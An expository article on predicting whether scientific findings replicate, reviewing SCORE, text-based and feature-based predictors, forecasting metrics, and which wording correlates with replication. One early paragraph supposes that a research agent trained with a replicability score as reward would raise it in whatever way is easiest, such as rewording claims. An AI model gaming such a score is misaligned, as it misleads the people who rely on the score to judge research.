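# Wording and style as predictors of replication, and how language models can rewrite them

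## What replication prediction is and what it reads in a paper

Replication prediction means estimating, before anyone repeats a study, how likely its claim is to hold up on new data. It grew out of large projects in psychology, economics and neighbouring fields that repeated hundreds of published studies and found that only about half of the claims held up. Some forecasters are people who read a paper and give odds or trade in a betting market. Others are models, called replication predictors, that take a paper and its metadata, such as journal, authors and year, and return a probability.

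Several of these models use a paper's prose as well as its statistics. Their scores can change with how certain, vague or upbeat the writing sounds, or how well the paper tells a story. A language model can now alter all of these in seconds without changing the study. It therefore matters what a paper's wording indicated in the first place, and whether it can still indicate anything when rewriting is so easy.

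### Testing a claim again

To replicate a claim is to test it with independent data. Often that means recruiting new participants, but the data may already exist, as when someone checks a finding about voters against a survey that the original study didn't use. To reproduce a result is to run the same analysis on the same data and see whether the same numbers come out. Researchers have confused these terms for years. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinates many such efforts, called work that collected new data the "Reproducibility Project". Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) uses the definitions given here and reserves a third term, robustness, for other defensible analyses of the same data.

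The distinction matters because a chance result will appear again when someone reruns the analysis on the same data. Suppose forty students happen to remember more words after drinking tea. Anyone who reanalyzes their data will find the same effect, so researchers would need to test other students to discover that it was a fluke.

The largest recent body of evidence on both checks comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of 865 researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of 143 papers reproduced at least approximately, while 49% of 164 papers replicated. The samples differ, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Missing data also limits reproduction, as the teams could obtain data for just 24% of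 the 600 papers they checked.

### Why a forecast would be useful

SCORE began in 2019 and released its main results in April 2026. It completed replications for 164 of the 3,900 papers in its pool, or about 4%. The New York Times (2026) reports that scientists put out more than 10 million studies and other publications a year, so nearly every claim will go without a replication, however much funders spend.

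Scoring a paper costs almost nothing compared with replicating it. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public contest that opened in 2025, invited automated methods that might do in a few seconds what now takes experts or laboratories far longer. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) lists uses for such scores: choosing which studies to replicate first, deciding where to focus verification, and helping decision-makers judge how far to trust a claim. Adam Russell, who conceived SCORE at DARPA, wanted a kind of credit score for science, but the project's leaders said in April 2026 that automated methods were not yet accurate enough to provide one.

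A newer possible use of the score is as a reward for training a research agent, an AI system that carries out studies and writes up the claims. A rough score may be good enough for ranking old papers, since nobody wrote them with the score in mind. But an agent rewarded for a high score has a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest.

### What counts as a success

A predictor learns from past replications, each labeled by whether the claim replicated. That label can depend on the criterion for success. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, judged SCORE's replications by thirteen yes-or-no criteria, applying each to as many of the 164 papers as it fit. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the criteria.

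A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and the success rate by this criterion is 49.3%. The strictest criterion requires the original effect size to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, the range of values that the new data leave plausible. The most lenient requires the effect to be significant when the old and new data are pooled.

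A hypothetical study with SCORE's median values shows how widely these criteria can differ. The correlation is 0.25 among 206 people in the original study and 0.10 among 545 in the replication. The replication result is significant (p is about 0.02) and in the same direction as the original, so the claim replicates by the usual criterion. But the replication's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes 0.25, so the claim fails by the strictest criterion. Pooling the samples gives a correlation of about 0.14, which is clearly significant, so the claim passes by that criterion, partly because the pooled data include the original result that the replication was meant to test.

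Tyner and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.51 across all pairs of criteria, with a range from 0.20 to 0.98. The highest correlation was between statistical significance and the replication researchers' own judgement of success, which almost always followed the p-value. No criterion is generally accepted as the best. "It replicated" still usually means that the result was significant in the original direction, mostly because this criterion is simple and fits nearly any design. Even by this criterion, the replication rate is 49.3% when claims are weighted by paper and 55.1% when each of the 274 claims is counted separately.

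Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, object to any binary verdict on whether a claim replicates. Repeat experiments differ in participants, materials and procedure, so each has its own chance of success, and one yes-or-no result per experiment can't show how much those chances vary. If the outcomes have a modest correlation of 0.15, fifty replications of a claim with a true average success rate of 80% can plausibly give an estimate as low as 46%, and fifty of a claim with a true average rate of 20% can plausibly give one as high as 54%.

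The overlap comes from an idealised model that, according to the paper, does not describe how replication projects run, and it concerns the replication rates that people quote for findings and whole fields. The more modest point, that a training label usually reflects a single replication attempt, matters more for prediction. A claim that would replicate in seven out of ten attempts still enters the training set as either "replicated" or "not replicated".

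### Evidence, context and wording

To predict whether a claim will replicate, Chakravorti and colleagues extracted 41 features for each claim, including the statistical evidence, author characteristics, measures of the journal's standing and funding acknowledgements. Other models use the text itself. To understand what rewriting could affect, it helps to sort these inputs by what someone would have to do to change them.

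Evidential features are the study's sample size, effect size, p-value and type of effect (for example, a plain difference between two groups, or an interaction in which one factor alters the effect of another). Contextual features are the journal, authors and topic. Wording features, such as hedges, certainty words, tone and story structure, can change while the study and its results stay the same.

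These features differ greatly in how easily someone can change them without changing the study. Going from 40 participants to 400 means recruiting 360 more people, which makes it a different study, and publishing in a better journal requires that journal to accept the paper. But an author can change "suggests" to "shows" in seconds, and nobody regards that as fraud. Typing a false sample size is just as quick, but it is fraud, and other people can sometimes catch it by asking for the data.

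A model that predicts replication from a paper's text can use more than its wording and style. The text also contains the number of participants, the name of the statistical test, and words that indicate the topic. Accurate predictions might come from any of these, so they don't by themselves show that hedges or tone contributed.

### Hedges and boosters

Hedges and boosters are the easiest wording features to define. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "it seems likely that". A booster strengthens a claim, such as "clearly", "definitely" or "demonstrates". Hedges are common in scientific writing. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, reports 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words in 56 research articles from eight disciplines, or about 85 per article.

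Hyland, a linguist, gives three reasons why academics hedge. The first is accuracy, because when the evidence for a causal link is incomplete, "X may cause Y" describes the state of knowledge better than "X causes Y". The second is self-protection, since a writer who has committed to less has less to lose if the claim later proves wrong. The third is courtesy, because a hedge acknowledges that the writer still has to win colleagues' agreement.

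Accuracy and self-protection both give an author with a small sample or unreliable measurements some reason to hedge, and Hyland mentions both circumstances. Courtesy is a reason to hedge regardless of the data. Hyland adds that it is often impossible to identify a single motive for a given hedge, which makes hedges harder to use as a measure of the evidence.

Hedging also varies by field. Marketing articles in the same collection had 20.0 hedges per 1,000 words, and electrical engineering articles had 8.2. A predictor that counted hedges across fields would therefore partly be detecting the field.

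Boosters are also hard to interpret. Hyland (2008), in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, describes them as a way to express certainty and to show involvement and solidarity with readers. He adds that writers tend to back ideas that are already likely to be accepted. Some people also like to sound sure, such as a sociologist he interviewed who wanted a strong, committed voice and explained that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say".

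Here is an invented result, from an experiment with 60 people in each of two groups, in a hedged version:

> Participants who recalled a kindness gave somewhat more to charity than controls, t(118) = 2.85, p = .005, d = 0.52, which suggests that recalling kindness may increase generosity.

And in a boosted version:

> Participants who recalled a kindness gave markedly more to charity than controls, t(118) = 2.85, p = .005, d = 0.52, which clearly demonstrates that recalling kindness increases generosity.

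Both versions report the same statistics (d = 0.52 means that the two group averages lie about half a standard deviation apart). Nobody has recruited another participant or rerun an analysis, so the rewriting has not changed the study.

Although "may increase" claims less than "increases", a replication team would test both sentences with the same experiment and get the same result, so both have the same chance of replicating. If a predictor gives them different scores, at least one score must be wrong.

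### From words to scores

There are two common ways to turn such sentences into numbers a model can use. The first is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in fixed psychological and grammatical categories. If its list of tentative words included "somewhat", "suggests" and "may", the hedged sentence would score 3 out of 20 words, or 15% (not counting the statistics), and the boosted one 0%. The method is transparent but a little crude, because a word count doesn't distinguish a "may" that expresses caution about a causal claim from one that expresses politeness towards a rival.

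An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning and use of a word or text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. With two numbers per word, for example, "may" could be (0.9, 0.2), "might" (0.8, 0.3) and "demonstrates" (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. A model trained on embeddings can detect hedging without a list of hedging words, but the same numbers also encode topic, method and field, which are hard to separate from hedging afterwards.

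Two measures are often used to judge the predictions. One is AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random claim that replicated above a random claim that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For example, if two claims that replicated received 0.8 and 0.5, and two that failed received 0.6 and 0.3, the replicating claim has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

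The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. The same four predictions give squared gaps of 0.04, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.09, which average to a Brier score of 0.185. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would get 0.25.

Halving all four predictions keeps them in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.75, but the Brier score worsens to about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The order may be all that matters for deciding which papers to replicate first, but anyone who wants to act on the probability itself needs the Brier score. The Center for Open Science uses the Brier score to rank entries in its contest.

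After the contest's second round, the Center for Open Science wrote that models would have to score below 0.20 consistently before automated prediction could count as a viable solution for evaluating research. That threshold is demanding because each label comes from a single replication. In the earlier example of a claim that would replicate in seven attempts out of ten, a forecaster who knew that figure exactly would answer 0.7 and still score 0.21 on average, because the replication would fail three times in ten.

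## How well models trained on paper text predict replication

The best-known attempt to predict replication from prose is *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, by Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020) at Northwestern University. They removed the numbers from psychology papers and trained a model on the words. Reviewers, by contrast, usually judge a study by its data, statistical models and sample size, and pay little attention to how the paper reads.

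According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), an article from the university's business school, Uzzi drew on discourse analysis, a branch of psychology that finds that people phrase their sentences differently depending on how confident they are. He thought a researcher might have a concern about an experiment without being fully aware of it, and that the concern might affect the wording of the paper in a way a machine could detect. His original idea was therefore about the wording itself, not what the text reveals about the study. It is harder to show that the model detects this kind of signal than to show that it predicts replication.

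### How the text model works

The researchers first counted how often each word appeared next to every other word in two million scientific abstracts, and used the counts to make an embedding for each word. This step didn't use replication results, which existed for only a few hundred papers, too few to show how scientists use words in general.

The researchers then trained the model on the full text of 96 psychology studies from a large replication project that the Open Science Collaboration published in 2015. About 60% of the studies had failed to replicate. The researchers removed the statistics and kept the prose description of each study, which Uzzi calls the narrative.

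Yang and colleagues labeled each paper with the replication team's own verdict on whether the study had replicated. In the 2015 project, 39% of studies replicated by that verdict, but 68% showed a significant effect in the original direction when researchers pooled the old and new data. A model that predicts the first outcome well may be a poor guide to the second. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, a philosopher's analysis of AI tools for evaluating science, Lee (2026) objects that Yang and colleagues describe their model as predicting "replicability" in general and then recommend it for raising confidence in findings. She thinks the pooled evidence is the better measure for that purpose.

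The last step is a classifier, which turns the numbers that represent a paper into a probability. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt a later version of the model and listed its parts. It used word2vec, a program that produces embeddings from neighbouring words, and TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word more weight the more often a paper uses it and less weight the more papers use it. The two are commonly combined by multiplying each word's embedding by its weight and adding up the results to get one list of numbers for the whole paper. The model then used two standard methods, logistic regression and a random forest, to find patterns that separated replicating papers from failed ones. Logistic regression gives each number a weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability. A random forest averages the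 results of many decision trees, each of which sorts papers by a series of cutoffs.

TF-IDF gives little weight to hedges that appear in most papers. If 99 out of 100 papers contain the word "may" and only five contain "priming" (a technique in which a brief cue is supposed to influence later behaviour), the simplest version of TF-IDF gives one use of "priming" about 300 times as much weight as one use of "may". A model that uses these weights may therefore depend far more on a paper's topic than on how cautiously it is written, although rarer hedges would carry more weight than "may".

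### How accurate it was

Yang and colleagues tested the model on 317 other studies from psychology and economics. Its predictions were correct for 65% to 78% of them, depending on the test.

These figures need a baseline for comparison. If 60% of the papers in a set fail to replicate, a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right 60% of the time without reading any of them. Accuracy of 78% would be a substantial improvement on that and 65% a small one, though the failure rate differs between test sets.

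It's also slightly unclear whether the higher figure is accuracy or AUC. The journal abstract calls it accuracy, but *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019), a conference abstract on the same work, gives 0.78 as the highest AUC. This matters because accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, can be several points lower than AUC.

The researchers trained three versions of the model, one on text, one on reported statistics and one on both. The text version was more accurate than the statistics version. Uzzi later went further in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (2023), saying that the numerical values were "basically uncorrelated with replication". He explained that a paper may have 5,000 words and only five important numbers, so the text can hold more information.

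That doesn't show that style predicts replication better than evidence does. Someone who read only a paper's prose could usually tell a laboratory experiment on students from a national survey and make a fair guess at which had the larger sample.

### The check for persuasion and novelty words

Yang and colleagues checked whether a text model gives higher scores to papers that sound convincing. They found no evidence of bias from persuasion words, from novelty words such as "remarkable" and "unexpected", or from topics, journals, disciplines or base rates of failure. Replication did correlate with n-grams, which are runs of several words, such as "participants then rated". People have trouble keeping track of such combinations over a whole paper.

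The null result for persuasion and novelty words suggests that the model doesn't simply give high scores to papers with boastful wording or low scores to papers with claims of surprising findings. This result may not extend to hedges, tone or story structure. N-grams don't show whether the model relies on style, because a phrase like "participants then rated" could indicate a method, a field or a writing habit.

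According to Kellogg Insight, the researchers checked for bias from an author's gender or a prestigious institution by adding this information to the training data and rerunning the experiments, and the predictions hardly changed. That is a reasonable test for information outside the text, but it would be a weak test for persuasion words, which are already in the text. If the model already relied on those words, adding a separate count of them would not change the predictions. A more direct test would be to change the wording of a paper without changing the study, and see whether the score changes.

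"We're really not sure why it works the way it does," Uzzi told Kellogg Insight about the model, and he called the research very preliminary.

### Scoring a whole discipline

Wu, Yang and Uzzi later enlarged the training set from 96 to 388 replicated studies. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (2023), they used the model to score 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published in two decades. On papers with known replication outcomes, the model had an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 68%.

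Mottelson and Kontogiorgos tried to reproduce these figures with the original data and parts of the original code, and got an AUC of 0.68. The AUC rose to 0.76 after they removed duplicate papers, tuned the settings and dropped the embeddings, leaving only TF-IDF weights and a random forest. With 348 papers, the difference between 0.74 and 0.76 means very little. But weighted counts of the words in a paper seem to have been enough without the embeddings.

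The mean score across the 14,126 papers was 0.42. Experiments averaged about 0.39 and other kinds of study about 0.50. Personality psychology averaged 0.55 and organizational psychology 0.50. Papers by authors with more publications and citations scored higher, and papers with more media attention scored lower. The prestige of the author's university made no difference.

These are all averages of predictions, though Wu and colleagues sometimes write as if they had observed the outcomes, as when they state that experiments "replicate at a significantly lower rate" than other studies. Nobody has repeated most of the 14,126 studies. Phrases such as "randomly assigned" indicate that a paper reports an experiment, so if experiments replicated less often in the training set, the model could give every new experiment a lower score, whether or not it is sound.

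AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, a post by two critics who also co-wrote a letter to the journal, objects that 388 papers is a tiny training set and that the 14,126 papers came from very different journals and subfields. Wu and colleagues had tested for this by training the model on one subfield and applying it to another. The critics reply that the training papers still mostly come from prestigious journals, and that someone considered each of them important enough to replicate. That objection seems right to me about the individual scores, since a test within a selected group of papers can't show how well the model works outside it.

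Wu and colleagues removed the statistics from the text, but their model's scores still correlated with the papers' p-values (−0.42) and sample sizes (0.31). They took this as indirect evidence that the model had found something real. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos got correlations of −0.23 and 0.46 in their first rerun, but their scores also correlated with features of style, such as the number of nouns. The correlations with p-values and sample sizes suggest that the prose carries some information about the statistical evidence even without the numbers.

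### A model without prose

In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained a model on coded characteristics of studies instead of the papers' text. They used 131 studies from four replication projects in psychology and economics, including the 2015 project that supplied Yang and colleagues' training papers. Of the 131 replications, 56 found a significant effect in the original direction. The model's inputs were statistical (sample size, effect size, p-value, type of effect) and descriptive (number of authors, citations, length of the paper, how the experimenters paid participants).

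A random forest trained on these inputs had an AUC of 0.77 and an accuracy of 70% in cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data, training the model on one part and testing it on the rest. It correctly classified 80% of failed replications and 56% of successful ones, using a predicted replication probability of 50% as the cutoff.

Chance affects each replication, so even a perfect model couldn't reach 100% accuracy. Altmejd and colleagues calculate that 69% accuracy is 38% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, or 48% of the way to a more realistic ceiling of 90%.

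Cross-validation can overstate a model's accuracy when researchers use the same results to choose between methods, as they did here. So they also registered forecasts for 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had run the replications. The model predicted 15 of the 21 outcomes correctly (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. The test was small but strict, because nobody could adjust the model after seeing the outcomes.

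The original p-value, the effect size and the statistical power they imply mattered most. These three measures contain nearly the same information. A model that used only effect size and p-value did worse than the full random forest, but about as well as a linear model with every input.

Interaction effects also replicated less often than other effects, at 8 of 41 (20%) compared with 48 of 90 (53%). If tea improves memory only in tired people, that is an interaction, whereas an improvement across people in general is a main effect. Interactions usually take larger samples to detect. Researchers who fail to find the main effect they hoped for may also report one that appears in only part of the data, which is more likely to be a fluke. Altmejd and colleagues add that the replications of interactions may have been too small, so the true gap could be narrower.

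Longer papers, more authors and a lack of performance pay for participants were each associated with a lower predicted chance of replication. Paper length is the only one of these inputs that an author can change without changing the study. Altmejd and colleagues warn that length would gradually become less useful as a predictor if scientists started shortening papers to raise their scores.

The results from Altmejd and colleagues seem to conflict with Uzzi's remark that the numbers were basically uncorrelated with replication. In their data, the rank correlation with replication had an absolute value of 0.38 for p-values and 0.26 for effect sizes, which is modest but well above zero. The disagreement may arise because they coded the statistics of the specific test that a team later repeated. A paper may report dozens of tests, and prediction is much harder for a model that receives them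 all with no indication of which one was repeated.

The two approaches perform similarly overall, with an AUC of 0.77 for coded characteristics and 0.74 for the larger text model. They used different data, so these figures don't show which is better. The figures also don't show whether adding text to coded characteristics improves prediction, a question that *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024) later examined.

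### Human forecasters

The usual standard for a replication predictor is a prediction market. Scientists read a batch of papers and bet on which will replicate, and the final price of each bet is used as the probability that the paper will replicate. Yang and colleagues write that their model does about as well as such markets, which are 71% to 85% accurate according to Kellogg Insight.

Altmejd and colleagues report slightly lower accuracy for the prediction markets. In the 55 studies for which they had prices, the market was right 65.5% of the time, slightly less often than their model. When they added two later projects, the markets were right in 76 of 104 studies, or 73%.

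The model, a prediction market and a survey of researchers all covered the same studies in the 21 preregistered forecasts. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.30 for the market, 0.35 for the survey and 0.43 for the model. By this measure, the model did only a little better than a constant forecast of 0.5, which would have had a gap of 0.50. The traders had seen the replication plans, and the model's inputs also included details of each planned replication.

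A prediction market needs many experts and can take months to produce results, whereas a text model takes minutes per paper. The model's forecasts could therefore be useful even if they are somewhat less accurate.

### The machine systems built for SCORE

The DARPA programme SCORE funded a more ambitious attempt. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems whose methods included artificial prediction markets, models with interpretable features, graphs of connected facts, and programs that parse the structure of a paper's argument.

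None of the systems could tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones, but they achieved what Rajtmajer and colleagues call modest calibration to the distribution of human judgements. These results are compatible. If experts scored most claims between 0.4 and 0.8, a system could produce scores with the same spread and still give the high ones to the wrong claims.

The developers of these systems had a large set of human judgements but only a limited set of replication outcomes, and they designed the systems to predict what experts would say. Yang and colleagues instead trained on outcomes directly. A system that imitates experts inherits their mistakes and adds its own, so its failure doesn't prove that a paper's text has no predictive value. The failure does show that sophisticated methods and extensive data on opinions couldn't make up for the shortage of actual replications.

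### The public contest

The Center for Open Science's Predicting Replicability Challenge invited outside teams to try to predict replication more accurately. For each claim, the organizers supplied details of the article, a passage stating the result, and the effect size and p-value where available. Teams returned the probability that the claim would replicate. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, and the outcomes in Round 1 were still unpublished, so no model could retrieve them.

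| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | Overall replication rate | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth and top-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 33% and 78% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 29% and 61% |

The Center for Open Science reported in November 2025 that every team in Round 1 did better than random numbers but worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. The teams could train on hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects, but that didn't help much. One plausible reason is that those projects covered a narrower range of research than SCORE did.

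Before Round 2, the organizers released the outcomes from Round 1. All eight returning teams then improved from worse than 0.25 to better than 0.25, so the arrival of seven new teams can't fully explain the improvement. The Center for Open Science concluded that the teams had picked up a signal they had missed in the first round. Access to outcomes from the same programme may explain this, though the teams also had time to improve their methods. Most scores still fell in the same range whether or not the claim replicated.

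Round 3 moved to a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, and performance became more uneven. The Center for Open Science attributes part of the decline to weaker calibration. The teams had previously seen replication rates of 52% and 55%, but the rate in Round 3 was 46%. A forecaster who answered 0.55 for every claim in that round would have had a Brier score of about 0.257. A model that relied only on an outdated base rate could therefore score just above the 0.25 benchmark, but this doesn't explain the much higher scores that several teams received.

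The models still ranked the claims fairly well in Round 3. But with 41 claims, the top-rated fifth was only about eight claims per team, and different teams could often pick the same ones. The published comparisons also use each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes were known. This makes the results of all three rounds look somewhat better than someone choosing a model in advance could expect.

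We can't tell from the contest whether predictions improved after Round 1 because models got better at extracting information from prose. Teams could use any method, including language models, AI agents and conventional machine learning, and the organizers' reports on the three rounds don't describe what each team's model read. One sample claim from Round 1 begins "As we predicted" and reports an F-test, and the entry beside it lists an effect size of 0.11 and a p-value of .006. A model could have used the confident opening, the statistics, the topic or, if the team had looked it up, the whole article. The Center for Open Science has promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated predictions.

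## Which wording goes with successful replication

*The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) used 299 studies to test whether a paper's text helps predict replication when a model already has the sample size, the p-value and the topic. It also counted particular kinds of words, so it is the main source for claims about the wording of replicable research.

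They found that text slightly improves predictions of replication, and that studies that replicated and studies that failed differ in their use of certain word categories. The evidence is stronger for the overall improvement than for most of the individual categories.

### The studies and the measurements

The 299 studies come from 272 papers in psychology and behavioural economics. Other researchers had repeated each study under a preregistered plan, meaning they recorded their methods before collecting data. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project contributed 96 of the studies. Of the replications, 42% succeeded, judged in most cases by the usual criterion.

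Herzenstein and colleagues collected each study's effect size, p-value, number and kind of participants, type of effect, subject keywords, publication year and citations, along with the authors' seniority and whether the original authors helped with the replication. These details matter because the studies that replicated had stronger original evidence. Their average p-value was 0.012, compared with 0.027 for the studies that failed to replicate, and their average effect size was a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.34.

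The researchers used the abstract, the whole paper and the focal study, which is the passage from methods to discussion about the study that another team repeated. They turned each text into numbers in two ways. To make embeddings, they used 2,420 other papers from the same journals to learn 100 numbers for each word, then averaged those numbers over all the words in the text. They also calculated what we call style measures, which are LIWC word categories, a readability score and three scores for story structure.

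LIWC's word lists needed some cleaning first. The program had counted the surname Nosek as a biology word, because it begins with "nose", and "dummy" as an insult.

The story scores measure how closely a text follows the typical shape of a story. Staging, which sets the scene, is usually highest near the beginning. Plot progression rises throughout. Cognitive tension, the characters' struggle with a conflict, rises until about the middle and then falls. A score of 100 means the text follows the typical shape, and −100 means it follows the reverse.

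### How much the text improves prediction

The main model was a ridge regression, a form of logistic regression that keeps the weights small so that a model with many inputs doesn't fit a few hundred studies too closely. The researchers trained it on a random 80% of the studies, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with 10,000 random splits. They also trained it on papers published before 2012 and tested it on 63 studies from later papers.

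The table below shows the results for the text of the focal study. The last column gives the correlation between the model's predictions and prediction-market prices for the 99 studies that had market prices.

| Inputs | Average AUC, random splits | Splits in which it beat metadata alone | AUC, newer papers | Correlation with market prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.696 | n/a | 0.673 | 0.513 |
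| Embeddings | 0.703 | 53% | 0.782 | 0.605 |
| Style measures | 0.683 | 43% | 0.738 | 0.579 |
| Metadata and embeddings | 0.721 | 68% | 0.823 | 0.604 |
| Metadata and style measures | 0.713 | 65% | 0.781 | 0.618 |
| All three | 0.725 | 70% | 0.820 | 0.615 |

Adding all the text features to the metadata raised the average AUC from 0.696 to 0.725. In 100 pairs of studies, each with one success and one failure, the fuller model would rank the success higher in about three more pairs than the metadata model would. Adding only the style measures raised the AUC by 0.017. This gain is more relevant to wording, because the full set of text features includes embeddings, which also encode topic and method.

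The AUC varied from split to split with a standard deviation of about 0.06, twice the gain from adding text. Each test set has only about 60 studies, so the result depends heavily on which studies are in it. Comparing two models on the same split removes some of this noise, and the model with text had the higher AUC in 70.3% of these comparisons. But all 10,000 splits reuse the same 299 studies, so the comparisons are far from independent.

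Text alone did about as well as metadata alone, but combining them helped only a little. The combined model reached an AUC of 0.725. Under standard statistical assumptions, an ideal combination of two unrelated sources that each gave an AUC of 0.70 would reach about 0.77. Much of the useful information in the text is therefore probably also in the metadata, although a model with so few training examples may also miss some of the information in the text.

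The gain also depends on the type of model. Herzenstein and colleagues report a consistent gain across different models, with ridge regression doing best, but the results in their supplement vary more than that suggests. With an elastic net, a close relative of ridge regression, adding all the text raised the AUC only from 0.694 to 0.701. With XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.682 to 0.677. Even in the ridge model, adding abstracts to the metadata lowered the AUC from 0.675 to 0.666.

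The gain looks much larger in the test on newer papers, where the AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.820. This test matches how such a model would be used, trained on old papers and applied to new ones. But it was a single test on 63 studies, and the AUC can shift considerably depending on which studies are included. When the researchers excluded 39 studies without a long enough abstract for a separate analysis in the same article, the metadata-only model's AUC on newer papers rose from 0.673 to 0.767, even though it used no text.

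The correlation between the model's predictions and market prices rose from 0.513 to 0.615 when the researchers added text to the model's inputs. They conclude that the traders, who had read the papers, must have used information in the text, perhaps without knowing it. That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the model had already trained on the outcomes of all 299 studies, including the 99 with market prices. Extra inputs let a model fit known outcomes more closely. Prices averaged 0.72 for studies that later replicated and 0.52 for those that failed, so a closer fit to the outcomes would by itself bring the model's predictions nearer to the prices.

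### The words that differ

Herzenstein and colleagues ran two kinds of regression on the text of the focal study to find out which words predicted replication, and controlled for the metadata in both. One was a LASSO regression, which considers many features together and sets the weights of the less useful ones to exactly zero. The other considered one text feature at a time. The single-feature results are easier to interpret because they come with standard errors, and because many LIWC categories share words, which makes their separate contributions hard to tell apart in the LASSO.

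The main results are below. A positive coefficient means that more of the feature goes with successful replication.

| Feature | LASSO coefficient | Single-feature coefficient (standard error) | p below 0.05 | Common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 0.310 | 0.467 (0.170) | yes | each, more, all, both |
| Prepositions | 0.301 | 0.363 (0.169) | yes | of, in, to, for |
| Auxiliary verbs | 0.297 | 0.311 (0.167) | no | were, was, is |
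| Certainty | 0.182 | 0.301 (0.149) | yes | all, positive, completed, total |
| Question words | 0.350 | 0.262 (0.154) | no | which, when, who, whether |
| Future tense | −0.306 | −0.264 (0.157) | no | then, will, may, predicted, might |
| Third-person plural | −0.437 | −0.287 (0.171) | no | they, them, themselves |
| First-person plural | 0 | −0.289 (0.173) | no | we, our, us |
| "Reveal" words | −0.278 | −0.298 (0.160) | no | see, revealed, showed, shows |
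| Cognitive-tension arc | n/a | −0.324 (0.167) | no | n/a |
| Anxiety | −0.341 | −0.407 (0.184) | yes | aversion, pressure, anxiety, fear |
| Abstraction index | n/a | −0.414 (0.189) | yes | n/a |
| Positive emotion | −0.239 | −0.425 (0.180) | yes | positive, value, greater, strong |

The abstraction index rises when a text has fewer quantifiers, prepositions and articles ("the", "a", "an"). The idea is that these words tie a description to particular things and amounts, so a text with few of them tends to be vaguer.

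The single-feature coefficients show how the odds of replication change when a feature rises by one standard deviation. For a study with a 42% chance of replicating, the average in this data, one standard deviation more quantifiers with the same metadata would raise the predicted chance to about 54% (95% confidence interval 45% to 62%). One standard deviation more positive-emotion words would lower it from 42% to about 32%. These differences would be useful if they were real, but the intervals are wide.

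Story structure gave a borderline result. When the researchers entered all three story scores together, studies with a more typical rise and fall of cognitive tension replicated less often (p = 0.035). When they entered cognitive tension alone, the p-value was 0.053. The coefficient for cognitive tension was also negative in full papers and abstracts, which gives the result some support. The coefficient for staging was negative in the focal study but positive in the full paper and the abstract.

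The supplement shows no clear link between readability and replication. In the focal study, the coefficient for readability was 0.103 with a standard error of 0.159, a slight tendency for more readable papers to replicate that could easily be due to chance. The coefficients for the full paper and the abstract were even closer to zero. These results don't support a plain-language article from Columbia Business School, where some of the researchers work, which states that papers that failed to replicate were more readable.

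### Certainty, positivity and clout

Herzenstein and colleagues describe replicable studies as "confident" and failed ones as positive and written with clout. The three labels come from different word lists, so the findings don't contradict each other, even though all three could mean confidence in everyday speech.

Certainty words are absolute or exact terms, such as "all", "always", "never" and "clearly". Positivity here means favourable words, such as "strong", "important" and "best". Clout is language that conveys social standing or authority, which the researchers infer mostly from plural pronouns such as "we" and "they".

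Certainty words go with successful replication, while positive words and plural pronouns go with failure. Different ways of sounding confident could also have opposite associations with replication. In the earlier rewriting example, "clearly" is a certainty word, but changing "suggests" to "shows" adds a "reveal" word, and those tend to go with failure.

It's also doubtful how much certainty words reflect confidence. For example, a methods section might say "All participants completed both tasks." "All" and "completed" are certainty words, and "all" and "both" are quantifiers, so the sentence scores high on two categories that go with replication, yet it expresses no opinion about the result. The most common certainty words in the studies were "all", "positive", "completed", "total" and "accuracy", which fit easily into plain descriptions of procedures and data and were much more common than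 "clearly".

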